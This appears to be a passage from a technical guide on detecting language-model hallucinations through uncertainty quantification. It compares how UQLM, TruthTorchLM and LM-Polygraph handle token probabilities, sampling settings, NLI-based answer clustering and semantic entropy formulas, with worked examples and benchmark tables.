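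To detect missing token probabilities, code has to check that the logprobs list contains a value for every token, because a reply can include the field without any values. OpenAI's sample reply from a reasoning model has an empty list in the field, and Microsoft shows a GPT-5 reply from its Azure service with the field set to null. In a benchmark, dropping the answers without probabilities could distort the AUROC if their questions tend to be harder or easier than the rest.

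UQLM has had to fix its handling of logprobs several times:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.1 | 28 July 2025 | Handles missing logprobs in ensembles that use several responses |
| 0.2.2 | 1 August 2025 | Warns the user when logprobs are missing |
| 0.4.5 | 8 December 2025 | Fixes a check of the model's name made when retrieving logprobs |
| 0.5.10 | 15 April 2026 | Fixes extraction for Llama models and unusual cases with top-K alternatives |

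The fix in 0.4.5 suggests that UQLM uses the model's name to decide how to retrieve the probabilities, so a new model with an unfamiliar name could cause problems. CVS Health doesn't state whether the later bugs led to missing scores or wrong ones. Anyone who got token-probability results for a Llama model using a UQLM version before 0.5.10 should recompute them.

LiteLLM can also hide the problem. Its `drop_params` option removes settings a provider doesn't support instead of raising an error. LangCheck, another evaluation library, turns this option on in the same call that requests logprobs. The program then keeps running when a user switches providers, but LiteLLM may drop the request for logprobs. TruthTorchLM's generation function accepts LiteLLM's settings, so its users could create the same problem by turning on `drop_params`.

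Several small decisions can combine badly in the example code that Arize provides for using UQLM with Phoenix, its tool for monitoring language model applications. The function in this code defaults to a text-only mode. It also has a token-probability mode and an automatic mode, which uses token probabilities if the model object has an attribute named `logprobs`.

The attribute's presence doesn't show that the provider will return any probabilities. Python's test for an attribute passes even when its value is empty, so it shows only that the LangChain class has a place for the setting. For example, LangChain declares the attribute with an empty default value in its classes for text-completion models hosted by Fireworks and Together. UQLM takes chat models, so these two classes are only illustrations.

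The automatic mode also changes what the score means. In text-only mode, the function uses non-contradiction probability by default, and in token-probability mode it uses the probability of the least likely token. It writes either score to the same confidence column and applies the same threshold. For "KRAS G12C." in the sotorasib example, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The function defines risk as one minus confidence, so with a risk threshold of 0.3, the answer passes in text-only mode (risk 0.2) but gets a high-risk flag in token-probability mode (risk 0.5).

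The text-only mode can score responses and samples that the user has already saved, but the token-probability mode ignores them and generates new answers, so a score may appear beside a saved answer it doesn't describe. If a score comes back empty, the risk is empty too, and the function marks the answer as not high-risk because Python's standard table library returns "false" when it compares an empty number with a threshold. An application that relied on this flag would let unscored answers through. Setting the mode by hand avoids the guesswork, and a separate check for empty scores takes one line of code.

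### Calls per question

The call counts in the table cover the answering model and any judge, and include the call that produces the original response. For methods that need samples, the counts are based on five samples.

| Method | Minimum access | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability, probability margin, LARS or MARS | Token probabilities | 1 |
| SAPLMA or attention score | Internal states | 1 |
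| Verbalized confidence or one judge | Text | 2 |
| P(True) in UQLM | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Panel of three judges | Text | 4 |
| UQLM's consistency scorers | Text | 6 |
| Semantic density or CoCoA | Token probabilities | 6 |
| INSIDE | Internal states | 6 |
| BS Detector | Text | 7 |
| Self-detection with five rephrased questions | Text | At least 7 |

`BlackBoxUQ` computes all its chosen scorers from the same samples, so a user who already runs exact match can add semantic entropy without more calls. Raising the number of samples from 5 to 15, as in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, increases the total from 6 calls to 16.

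Every text-only score in the table needs at least one extra call, and reasoning makes each call more expensive because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens as output. In one OpenAI example, a reply uses 1,186 output tokens, including 1,024 for reasoning. Five more samples of that length would bring the total to 7,116 output tokens, although the user reads only one 162-token answer. Harder questions can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per reply. The OpenAI models that don't return probabilities are therefore also among the most expensive to sample.

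A team can save money by sampling only when a cheaper score is inconclusive. If a single judge settles 80% of questions and the rest get five samples each, the average is 3 calls per question, counting the original answer, instead of the 7 needed to do both every time. The risk is that the judge confidently approves a wrong answer that the samples would have exposed. A team can estimate how often that happens by running both methods on a few hundred graded questions before skipping any samples.

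## How sampling settings change a score

A consistency score depends on the library's sampling settings as well as the model's uncertainty. The table compares the default settings of UQLM and TruthTorchLM with those of LM-Polygraph.

| Setting | UQLM | TruthTorchLM | LM-Polygraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5 | No documented default | 10 |
| Temperature of the samples | 1.0 | No documented default; one example uses 0.7 | 1.0, unless the model's own settings differ |
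| Top-p | Taken from the user's model object | No documented default | 1.0, with top-k 50 |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Whatever the user puts in the chat | None |
| Length limit | None on generation; compares the first 2,000 characters | No documented default; examples use 64 or 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Original response | The user's own model settings | The user's generation settings | Most likely token at each step |

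Top-k sampling limits a model's choice of next token to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose combined probability reaches p.

UQLM's values come from *uqlm.scorers.black_box.BlackBoxUQ*, CVS Health's reference page for the toolkit's consistency class. The temperature of 1.0 applies only to the samples. The original response uses the temperature of the user's LangChain model object, which may be 0 in one project and the provider's default in another.

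Yaldiz and colleagues don't state the number of samples or the temperature they used in their 2025 evaluation, so nobody can reproduce their semantic entropy results from the paper alone. On their package page, the example for an open-weight model sets the temperature to 0.7, but the example for an API-only model doesn't set one. Such a call probably falls back on the model's own settings, which vary. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which introduced eccentricity and matrix degree, used a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama 2 and 1 for every other model.

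LM-Polygraph sets its sample count in `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.sample` and its other generation settings in `lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters`. For the latter, the user's configuration file overrides the model's own settings, and the library's defaults fill any gaps. The documentation gives top-k as 50 in the code but 1 in the description, which matters because a top-k of 1 would make every sample identical.

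### Number of samples

With m samples, exact match rate has only m + 1 possible values. Five samples give 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions will contain many ties. UQLM's semantic entropy also counts the original response, so five samples give six answers to cluster. Six answers allow only 11 combinations of cluster sizes, compared with 231 when there are 15 samples plus the original response.

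CVS Health's tutorial *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification* runs Gemini 1.5 Flash on 200 maths problems from GSM8K. Three of the first five answers get a perfect score from every scorer, although one of them is wrong (25 instead of 5). The tutorial then tunes a threshold for semantic entropy and gets 0.75. When one answer in six disagrees, the score is 0.749, so this threshold accepts only unanimous answers, as would a threshold of 0.9.

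Few samples also make a score unstable. The tutorial prints its results twice, evidently from two separate runs, and they differ for a question whose correct answer is 624:

| Run | Returned answer | Samples | Exact match | Semantic entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 312 | 156, 156, 312, 312, 720 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Second | 156 | 156, 312, 156, 156, 156 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Both answers are wrong, but at the tutorial's exact-match threshold of 0.6 the first would fail and the second would pass.

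A simple calculation shows how quickly more samples help. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on one question and 60% of the time on another, and that the original response is the usual answer in both cases. Exact match should rank the first question higher:

| Samples | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 5 | 79% | 16% | 6% |
| 15 | 96% | 2% | 1% |

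Small samples also underestimate semantic entropy because they miss some of the possible meanings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured this on 175 programming problems with GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, grouping programs by whether they behaved the same way. Average entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. Five samples can't give an entropy above ln 5, or 1.61, however uncertain the model is.

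UQLM converts entropy to a confidence score from 0 to 1, but scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable. If a model's answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is ln 2 regardless of the number of answers. UQLM divides the entropy by ln(m + 1), where m is the number of samples taken in addition to the original answer, and subtracts the result from 1. The confidence score is therefore 0.61 with 5 samples and 0.75 with 15, although the model is equally unsure in both cases. A team that changes the number of samples needs to reset its threshold.

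### Getting more from few samples

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tried to correct the underestimate. Counting treats the observed shares as the true ones, so five identical samples give an entropy of 0. Their Bayesian estimator instead considers all the distributions that could have produced the samples and averages their entropies. If there are K possible meanings and meaning j appears c_j times in N samples, the basic estimate is

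ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function (a smooth relative of the logarithm) and α is the strength of the prior belief that all meanings are equally likely. With two possible meanings and α = 1, five identical samples give 0.35 instead of 0, because a second meaning may simply not have appeared yet. The four-to-one split in the sotorasib samples gives 0.53, compared with 0.50 from counting.

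The full method also learns from 200 training questions how many meanings to expect, and it uses token probabilities to set a minimum probability for each meaning. For example, if one sentence naming G12C has a probability of 0.6, then the meaning "G12C" must have a probability of at least 0.6. Questions whose samples all agree get the same score from counting, but these minimums can separate them.

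Ciosek and colleagues tested three open-weight models on four question collections. For each of 1,000 prompts per combination, they generated 100 responses at a temperature of 1, then computed the scores from small subsets of them. They graded a separate answer generated at 0.1. These are the AUROC values averaged over the 12 combinations:

| Way of estimating semantic entropy | 2 samples | 5 samples |
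|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Weighting by length-normalised probability | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian estimator | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Going from two samples to five improves counting far more than it improves the Bayesian estimator, and with five samples the methods are close. Ciosek and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it draws more samples for hard questions. It needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. It also works with a single sample, because entropy must be low when one answer has a probability near 1.

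Neither UQLM nor TruthTorchLM lists this estimator among its methods, and it can't run on a text-only API. *SENECA* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, by estimating how many possible answers the samples missed.

The right number of samples depends on how many different answers a question can have. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that fewer than 20 were often enough for short factual answers. The study of generated code used 30, because models write many different wrong programs for hard problems. UQLM's default of five is sensible for trivia when cost matters, but probably too low for open-ended tasks.

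### Temperature

At temperature T, a token with an ordinary probability of pᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Temperatures below 1 favour the likeliest token, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Suppose one token decides between KRAS G12C, with a probability of 0.8, and KRAS G12D, with 0.2:

| Temperature | Probability of G12C | Chance that five samples all name G12C |
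|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 13% |

At a temperature of 0.1, sampled answers do not reveal the model's uncertainty, so *Generating with Confidence* suggests that sampling methods are unlikely to work at very low temperatures. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy on Mistral models at two temperatures and found that more hallucinations appeared certain at 0.5 than at 1. The sampling temperature may therefore explain why some errors in a benchmark are consistent across samples.

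High temperatures cause the opposite problem. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to about 0.09. The samples will then disagree mostly because they contain irrelevant tokens.

Top-p and top-k remove such unlikely tokens, though they can also remove real alternatives. If G12C had a probability of 0.92 and G12D had 0.08, a top-p of 0.9 would leave only G12C and every sample would agree. Without that limit, ten samples would include G12D at least once 57% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so sampling at LM-Polygraph's default of 1.0 can produce disagreement that their setting would prevent, even at the same temperature.

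Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures made samples on TriviaQA more varied but less accurate, and that AUROC peaked at a temperature of 0.5. They concluded that earlier work sampling at 1.0 had made entropy methods look weaker than they were. This result is weak evidence for using 0.5 as a default today, because it comes from OPT models released in 2022 and from the code whose tokenizer bugs the group later acknowledged. The group used 1.0 in its 2024 paper, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) followed that paper, drawing 20 samples at 1.0 and a final answer at 0.1.

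### The Monte Carlo Temperature study

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, an Amazon study, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested whether any single temperature works well across four open-weight models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and four question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SVAMP (maths) and BioASQ (biology). For each question, they drew five samples to compute the uncertainty scores, then graded a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1. Because the graded answer didn't change with the sampling temperature, differences in AUROC between temperatures came from the uncertainty scores.

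The best temperature varied with the model and dataset. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

Cecere and colleagues propose drawing each of the five samples at a different temperature: 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They compared this mixture with the best fixed temperature for each test, which they chose using the test results themselves. They also compared it with the temperature that did best on other models and datasets, and with a temperature picked at random. These are some of their AUROC values for semantic entropy:

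| Model and questions | Best fixed temperature | Mixture | Best on other tests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Falcon-40B, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Falcon-40B, SVAMP | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Falcon-7B, BioASQ | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Across all the tests and scoring methods, the mixture fell short of the best fixed temperature by an average of 3.77%, compared with 5.34% for the temperature chosen on other tests and 5.85% for a random one. The mixture beat the temperature chosen on other tests in 63% of cases and the random one in 72%.

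Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically on a par with the best fixed temperature. That is too generous for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the mixture trails by 0.07 on 1,000 questions. Its average advantage over a temperature chosen on other tests is only about 0.01 in AUROC. But it needs no tuning or extra samples, and it avoided a large loss on SVAMP.

UQLM uses one temperature setting for all the samples, but a user can mix temperatures by generating the five responses separately and passing them to `score`. This isn't possible with GPT-6.2, which doesn't accept a temperature.

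### Prompts and length limits

When the user's prompts are plain strings, UQLM adds a default system prompt that doesn't specify answer length. In their example for TruthTorchLM, Yaldiz and colleagues use a system prompt with an instruction to give short and precise answers. A model asked for the capital of France might therefore reply "Paris" with the TruthTorchLM prompt and in a full sentence with the UQLM prompt. That difference alone would change both exact match and the token-probability scores.

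CVS Health's tutorial tells Gemini to return only the final number, which suits exact match. Gemini got only 36% of these school maths problems right, probably because that instruction left it no room to work through them. *SENECA* instead asks for sentence-length answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

Earlier messages in a chat can also be part of the prompt. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, they had little effect on most methods, though the attention score got worse. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, three earlier maths questions with answers improved the token-probability methods, perhaps because they served as examples.

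Length limits can hide disagreement between responses. With a cap of 100 tokens, a model that explains its reasoning may stop before it reaches an answer, and the library will compare only the explanations. UQLM doesn't cut off generation, but it shortens each response to 2,000 characters for the NLI model, so two long reports that differ only in their conclusions may look the same.

### When UQLM replaces the answer

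UQLM's `use_best` option is on by default and can replace the original response with a sample from the most probable semantic cluster. CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.entropy.SemanticEntropy* lists the same default for UQLM's separate semantic entropy class. That class also draws five samples, according to CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy*.

The replacement can change both accuracy and AUROC. Take four questions, each with an original response and five samples:

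| Question | Clusters among the six answers | Semantic entropy score | Original response | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 right | 1.00 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 5 right, 1 wrong | 0.75 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 4 wrong, 2 right | 0.64 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | 3 right, 2 wrong, 1 wrong | 0.44 | Right | Right |

The original responses are 50% accurate and the returned answers 75%. The semantic entropy scores are the same in both cases because the six answers haven't changed. But AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because the answer to question 2, which has a fairly high score, now counts as correct.

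AUROC can also fall when accuracy rises. If question 2 had the same split as question 4, its score would be 0.44. Replacing its wrong original answer with a correct one would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, but AUROC would drop from 0.63 to 0.33 because one more correct answer would have a low score. A lower AUROC with `use_best` on therefore doesn't show that users are getting worse answers.

Exact match depends on the answer as well as the samples. For question 2 as shown in the table, it would be 0 for the wrong original answer and at least 0.8 for the replacement, if all the right answers have the same wording.

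The replacement happens only if the list of scorers includes semantic entropy, non-contradiction probability, entailment probability or the number of semantic sets. A run with exact match alone returns the original responses. Adding semantic entropy to that run can change the measured AUROC of exact match, because the grader receives different answers.

With `use_best` on, a developer who sets the model's temperature to 0 to get the most predictable answer may still receive a sample drawn at 1.0. The application also can't show any answer until all the samples have arrived. Setting `use_best=False` keeps the original response, which is safer for comparing UQLM's results with a study that graded original responses.

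## How answers are compared for meaning

After a library samples several answers, it compares them to find which ones agree. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, split consistency methods into an operator, which compares two answers and returns a number, and an aggregator, which combines those numbers into one score. Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy are different aggregators, but both usually use an NLI model built for another task as the operator. Hoche and colleagues argue that the operator matters more than the aggregator, although most research papers propose a new aggregator.

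### Strings, embeddings and BERTScore

Exact match compares two strings character by character, so "Paris" and "Paris." count as different answers, as do "5" and "5.0". To avoid this, UQLM's `BlackBoxUQ` accepts a postprocessor, a function the user writes to clean each response before the comparison. A few lines of code that strip punctuation or extract the final number can make exact match usable on answers that would otherwise rarely match.

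A sentence-embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means the answers are unrelated. UQLM adds 1 to the cosine and halves the result to fit its 0-to-1 scale, so even unrelated answers score about 0.5.

Embeddings reflect the topic of an answer more than the fact it states. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers, changed only the key fact in each, and compared the two versions with a general-purpose sentence encoder. The average cosine similarity across 1,000 pairs was 0.91, or about 0.96 on UQLM's scale. If four samples match the original response and a fifth contradicts it this subtly, the average score is 0.99, so a threshold that works for other scorers would accept almost every response.

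BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole answers. It matches each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. This average is the precision P when the matching starts from one answer and the recall R when it starts from the other. The score is 2PR / (P + R). If two answers have eight tokens each, seven match perfectly, and the tokens for "G12C" and "G12D" have a similarity of 0.8, the BERTScore is 0.975. The score is this high although the answers name different proteins. UQLM offers BERTScore but doesn't use it by default.

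How well these measures detect errors depends on the questions. In early experiments with UQLM 0.1.0, Bouchard and Chauhan found that, for answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, cosine similarity had one of the better F1-scores on AI2-ARC but ranked near the bottom on PopQA.

### Contradiction, entailment and neutral pairs

An NLI model returns a label and the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1. The result depends on which text comes first, as the premise, and which comes second, as the hypothesis. "KRAS G12C" entails "a mutant KRAS protein", but the reverse doesn't hold because KRAS has other mutations. UQLM therefore runs each pair in both directions.

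CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* gives the formula for one of the toolkit's main consistency scorers:

NCP = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ [c(y, yⱼ) + c(yⱼ, y)] / 2

Here y is the original response, yⱼ is sample j, m is the number of samples, and c is the contradiction probability. The formula averages c over the two directions, then over the samples, and subtracts the result from 1. The entailment scorer, which CVS Health's *Entailment Probability* defines, averages the entailment probability e in the same way but without the subtraction:

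EP = (1/m) Σⱼ [e(y, yⱼ) + e(yⱼ, y)] / 2

The two scorers agree on clear cases and diverge on neutral pairs. Suppose the original response is "KRAS G12C." and a sample reads "A protein found in lung tumours." Both could be true, so an NLI model might return these probabilities:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C. | A protein found in lung tumours. | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
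| A protein found in lung tumours. | KRAS G12C. | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The non-contradiction probability is 0.95 and the entailment probability is 0.04. Semantic density adds half the "neutral" probability to the entailment probability, so the pair's similarity would be about 0.50.

Non-contradiction scores a response too high when the samples are evasive. If all five samples were as vague as this one, the original response would still score about 0.95, although none of them supports it. Entailment scores longer answers too low when each adds its own details. NLI models also don't always label missing information as neutral. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant gave a high contradiction score to a sentence about a radio show even though the sample didn't mention the show.

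For long answers, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) defines both measures in one direction only, so measures with the same names may be calculated differently elsewhere.

### Sorting answers into clusters

Semantic entropy needs a yes-or-no decision about each pair. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) sets out the usual procedure as an algorithm:

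1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If the NLI model labels both directions as entailment, the answer joins that cluster.
4. If no cluster fits, the answer starts a new one.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for each remaining answer.

Take three answers to the sotorasib question: "KRAS G12C.", "A mutant KRAS protein." and "KRAS G12D." Suppose the NLI model finds that each specific answer entails the vague one, that the vague one is neutral towards both, and that the specific answers contradict each other. Entailment never holds in both directions, so each answer gets its own cluster. A looser rule could put two answers together whenever neither contradicts the other, and then the order matters:

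| Order of the answers | Entailment both ways | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| G12C, mutant KRAS, G12D | Three clusters | G12C with mutant KRAS; G12D alone |
| G12D, mutant KRAS, G12C | Three clusters | G12D with mutant KRAS; G12C alone |
| Mutant KRAS, G12C, G12D | Three clusters | All three together |

In the last row, the program puts G12C and G12D in one cluster because it compares each of them only with the vague answer. Semantic entropy is then 0, which indicates the most confidence. Under the strict rule, it is the maximum possible for three answers.

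The strict rule can also depend on the order, because an NLI model's judgements aren't always consistent with one another. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers with much wordier ones that gave the same fact, for instance "It is Paris." with a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average NLI similarity was only 0.29. Suppose that an NLI model accepts a short answer and a medium one as equivalent, and the medium one and a long one, but rejects the short and long pair. All three name G12C, yet the number of clusters depends on the order and on which members the program compares:

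| Order of the answers | Compare with the first member | Compare with every member | Merge all linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, long, medium | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium, short, long | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a cluster if the claim matches at least one member, then splits large clusters. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, links every pair of answers that passes the test and merges all connected answers. The order of comparison therefore doesn't affect the clusters, but a chain of near-matches can connect answers that mean different things, so *HEDGE* also filters out contradictions.

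CVS Health's *Normalized Semantic Negentropy* specifies mutual entailment for UQLM but doesn't explain which members of a cluster the library compares with a new response. The TruthTorchLM package page doesn't describe a clustering rule.

Programs differ in how they decide that an NLI model has found entailment. Some accept entailment if it is the most likely of the three labels, while *BEACON* (2026) requires a probability of at least 0.5 in each direction. A pair with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction would count as entailment under the first rule but not the second.

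The number of NLI runs increases as the answers disagree more, so questions with high uncertainty take the longest to score. With the usual procedure, six answers that all agree need 10 runs, and six that all differ need 30. With 16 answers, the maximum is 240.

### Default models and length limits

UQLM's defaults come from CVS Health's reference page for `BlackBoxUQ`, and TruthTorchLM's from the examples on its package page:

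| Setting | UQLM | TruthTorchLM |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | `microsoft/deberta-large-mnli` | `microsoft/deberta-large-mnli` in the examples |
| Sentence-embedding model | `all-MiniLM-L6-v2` | No documented default |
| Length limit for comparisons | First 2,000 characters of each response | No documented limit |

LM-Polygraph also uses a DeBERTa model, according to its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix*. So if two of these libraries give different results for the same answers, the cause is more likely to be the clustering rule or the text given to the NLI model than the model itself, unless the user has changed the model.

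The limit of 2,000 characters, about 300 words of English, prevents out-of-memory errors but can cut off a long answer's conclusion. A user can raise `max_length`, but the NLI model also has a limit on input length. A postprocessor that keeps only the conclusion is often better.

In UQLM version 0.5.2, released on 14 January 2026, CVS Health added an option to have a language model judge entailment in longer texts. The class `uqlm.nli.entailment.EntailmentClassifier` sends premises and hypotheses to any LangChain chat model and extracts entailment and contradiction scores from its replies. If it can't extract a score, it tries again, up to five times by default. The scorers for long answers have this option, but `BlackBoxUQ` still accepts only the name of a Hugging Face classifier. Its users therefore can't copy Farquhar and colleagues' setup, in which GPT-3.5 judged entailment, just by changing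 a setting.

Before version 0.5.4, released on 30 January 2026, UQLM added "sentence-transformers/" to the front of any embedding model name the user supplied. This ruled out models published under any other prefix, such as Jina AI's embedding model for code. Users now supply the full name, so scripts that specify `all-MiniLM-L12-v2` should now specify `sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L12-v2`. The same release let `WhiteBoxUQ` users choose the embedding model, which affects CoCoA.

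### Whether the question is part of the comparison

A short answer often makes sense only with its question. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives the example "How many students became heroes?" One response is "These three became heroes" and another lists three names. Both convey that the number is three, but their NLI similarity is 0.015.

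One-word answers have the same problem. Hoche and colleagues paired correct full-sentence answers with the bare reference answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris". NLI similarity averaged 0.27 over 1,000 pairs. "Paris" alone is not a claim, so it entails nothing about the capital of France. A model that sometimes answers in one word and sometimes in a sentence could look uncertain even if it names Paris every time.

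One remedy is to put the question before each answer in the NLI model's input. When a language model judges entailment, the prompt can include the question, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 and in *Propaganda AI* (2025), which uses GPT-4o-mini.

UQLM's `score` method takes responses and samples but no questions, so it compares saved answers without their questions. The formulas for non-contradiction and entailment also include only the answers. For clustering, `uqlm.nli.cluster.SemanticClusterer` has an optional `prompt` argument that is empty by default, but the documentation doesn't cover whether `generate_and_score` fills it in. Whether TruthTorchLM gives the question to its NLI model is also undocumented. In either library, a user can check by logging the text that reaches the NLI model during a single run.

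UQLM users can add the question to the front of every response and sample before calling `score`. This uses up some of the 2,000 characters. It also raises cosine similarity and BERTScore because all the texts then share an opening, so it makes sense only for the NLI scorers. Asking the model to answer in a complete sentence is simpler and avoids most of the problem.

### How much the choice changes the results

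McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared automatic clusters with a person's. They wrote prompts to generate 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and drew 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. An annotator sorted the responses by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotator about whether two responses belonged together:

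| Method | Responses with several meanings | Responses with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as entailment judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTaV3 NLI model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The small NLI model did about as well as GPT-4o-mini on this measure, although GPT-4o-mini had higher normalised mutual information (0.72 to 0.64) for responses with several meanings. McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model for their other experiments because it costs less. Embeddings did nearly as well with a good distance limit but much worse with a bad one, so a user who clusters by embeddings needs labelled examples to set the limit. With an agreement of 0.85, the NLI model would still misjudge about two of the 15 pairs formed by six answers.

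Hoche and colleagues measured the effect on error detection. They trained an encoder to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones further away. The training answers came from Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, and another language model labelled them right or wrong. The researchers then substituted this encoder for the usual operator in several methods and left the aggregators unchanged. They tested three text models and three vision-language models on three datasets each, with 20 samples per question at a temperature of 1. These are some of the AUROC values, averaged over the models:

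| Method and operator | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | All 18 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, NLI model | 0.674 | 0.577 | 0.488 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy, trained encoder | 0.725 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, NLI model | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.555 | 0.677 |
| Kernel language entropy, trained encoder | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue score, general sentence encoder | 0.707 | 0.785 | 0.554 | 0.679 |
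| Eigenvalue score, trained encoder | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.759 |

The trained encoder improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons. The weakest aggregator averaged 0.724 with the encoder, higher than the 0.682 that the best aggregator averaged with its usual operator. The encoder was also about 30 times faster than the NLI model, because it processes each answer once instead of processing each pair of answers.

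The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the starting point was unusually low. Semantic entropy with an NLI model averaged 0.577 on TriviaQA in Hoche and colleagues' tests, but Yaldiz and colleagues got 0.799 on the same dataset with LLaMA-3-8B, which leaves much less room to improve. The two studies used different models and sampling settings, and Hoche and colleagues' answers may also have varied more in length, which would split the NLI clusters.

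Hoche and colleagues also retrained their encoder without the question. The average AUROC for the eigenvalue score fell from 0.759 to 0.742, and the score dropped in all 18 combinations. The question therefore helps but accounts for only a small part of the improvement. This result comes from an encoder trained for the task, so an off-the-shelf NLI model might gain more or less from the question.

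Some papers change the comparison method without measuring the effect. The *OpenHalDet* benchmark computes semantic entropy with `roberta-large-mnli` because `deberta-large-mnli` didn't run in its software environment. CoCoA also compares answers differently in UQLM than in the paper that introduced it, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). The paper mainly uses a cross-encoder, a model that reads both answers together and rates their similarity, while UQLM uses the cosine similarity of separate embeddings. UQLM's CoCoA scores may therefore not match the paper's, even for the same answers and token probabilities.

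## One method name, several formulas

Two libraries can compute different semantic entropies from the same answers and the same clusters because they use different versions of the formula. For example, CVS Health's semantic entropy tutorial includes a multiple-choice question that GPT-4.1 mini had to answer with a single letter. Its original response was E, and of its ten samples, six were E and four were A. The correct answer was A. Single-letter answers can be clustered unambiguously, so any difference in entropy comes from the formula.

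### Whether the original response counts

UQLM adds the original response to the samples, which makes the split seven to four:

SE = −(7/11) ln(7/11) − (4/11) ln(4/11) = 0.655

confidence = 1 − 0.655 / ln 11 = 0.727

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses only the samples. The six-to-four split has an entropy of 0.673. *HalluScan* divides this by ln 10 to get a hallucination score of 0.292, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.708.

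If the original response had been A, UQLM would have counted six E and five A. The entropy would have been 0.689 and the confidence 0.713, while the samples alone would still have given 0.673. UQLM's score therefore depends slightly on which answer the user sees, and this can change the order of two questions:

| Question | Ten samples | Original response | Entropy of the samples | Entropy with the original |
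|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 3 | Agrees with the three | 0.611 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 8, 1 and 1 | Agrees with the eight | 0.639 | 0.600 |

The model looks more certain on question 1 when only the samples are counted, but more certain on question 2 under UQLM's method. UQLM's ranking probably predicts errors better, because the answer the user sees to question 1 is a minority answer. The effect is larger with UQLM's default of five samples, where the original response is one of only six answers.

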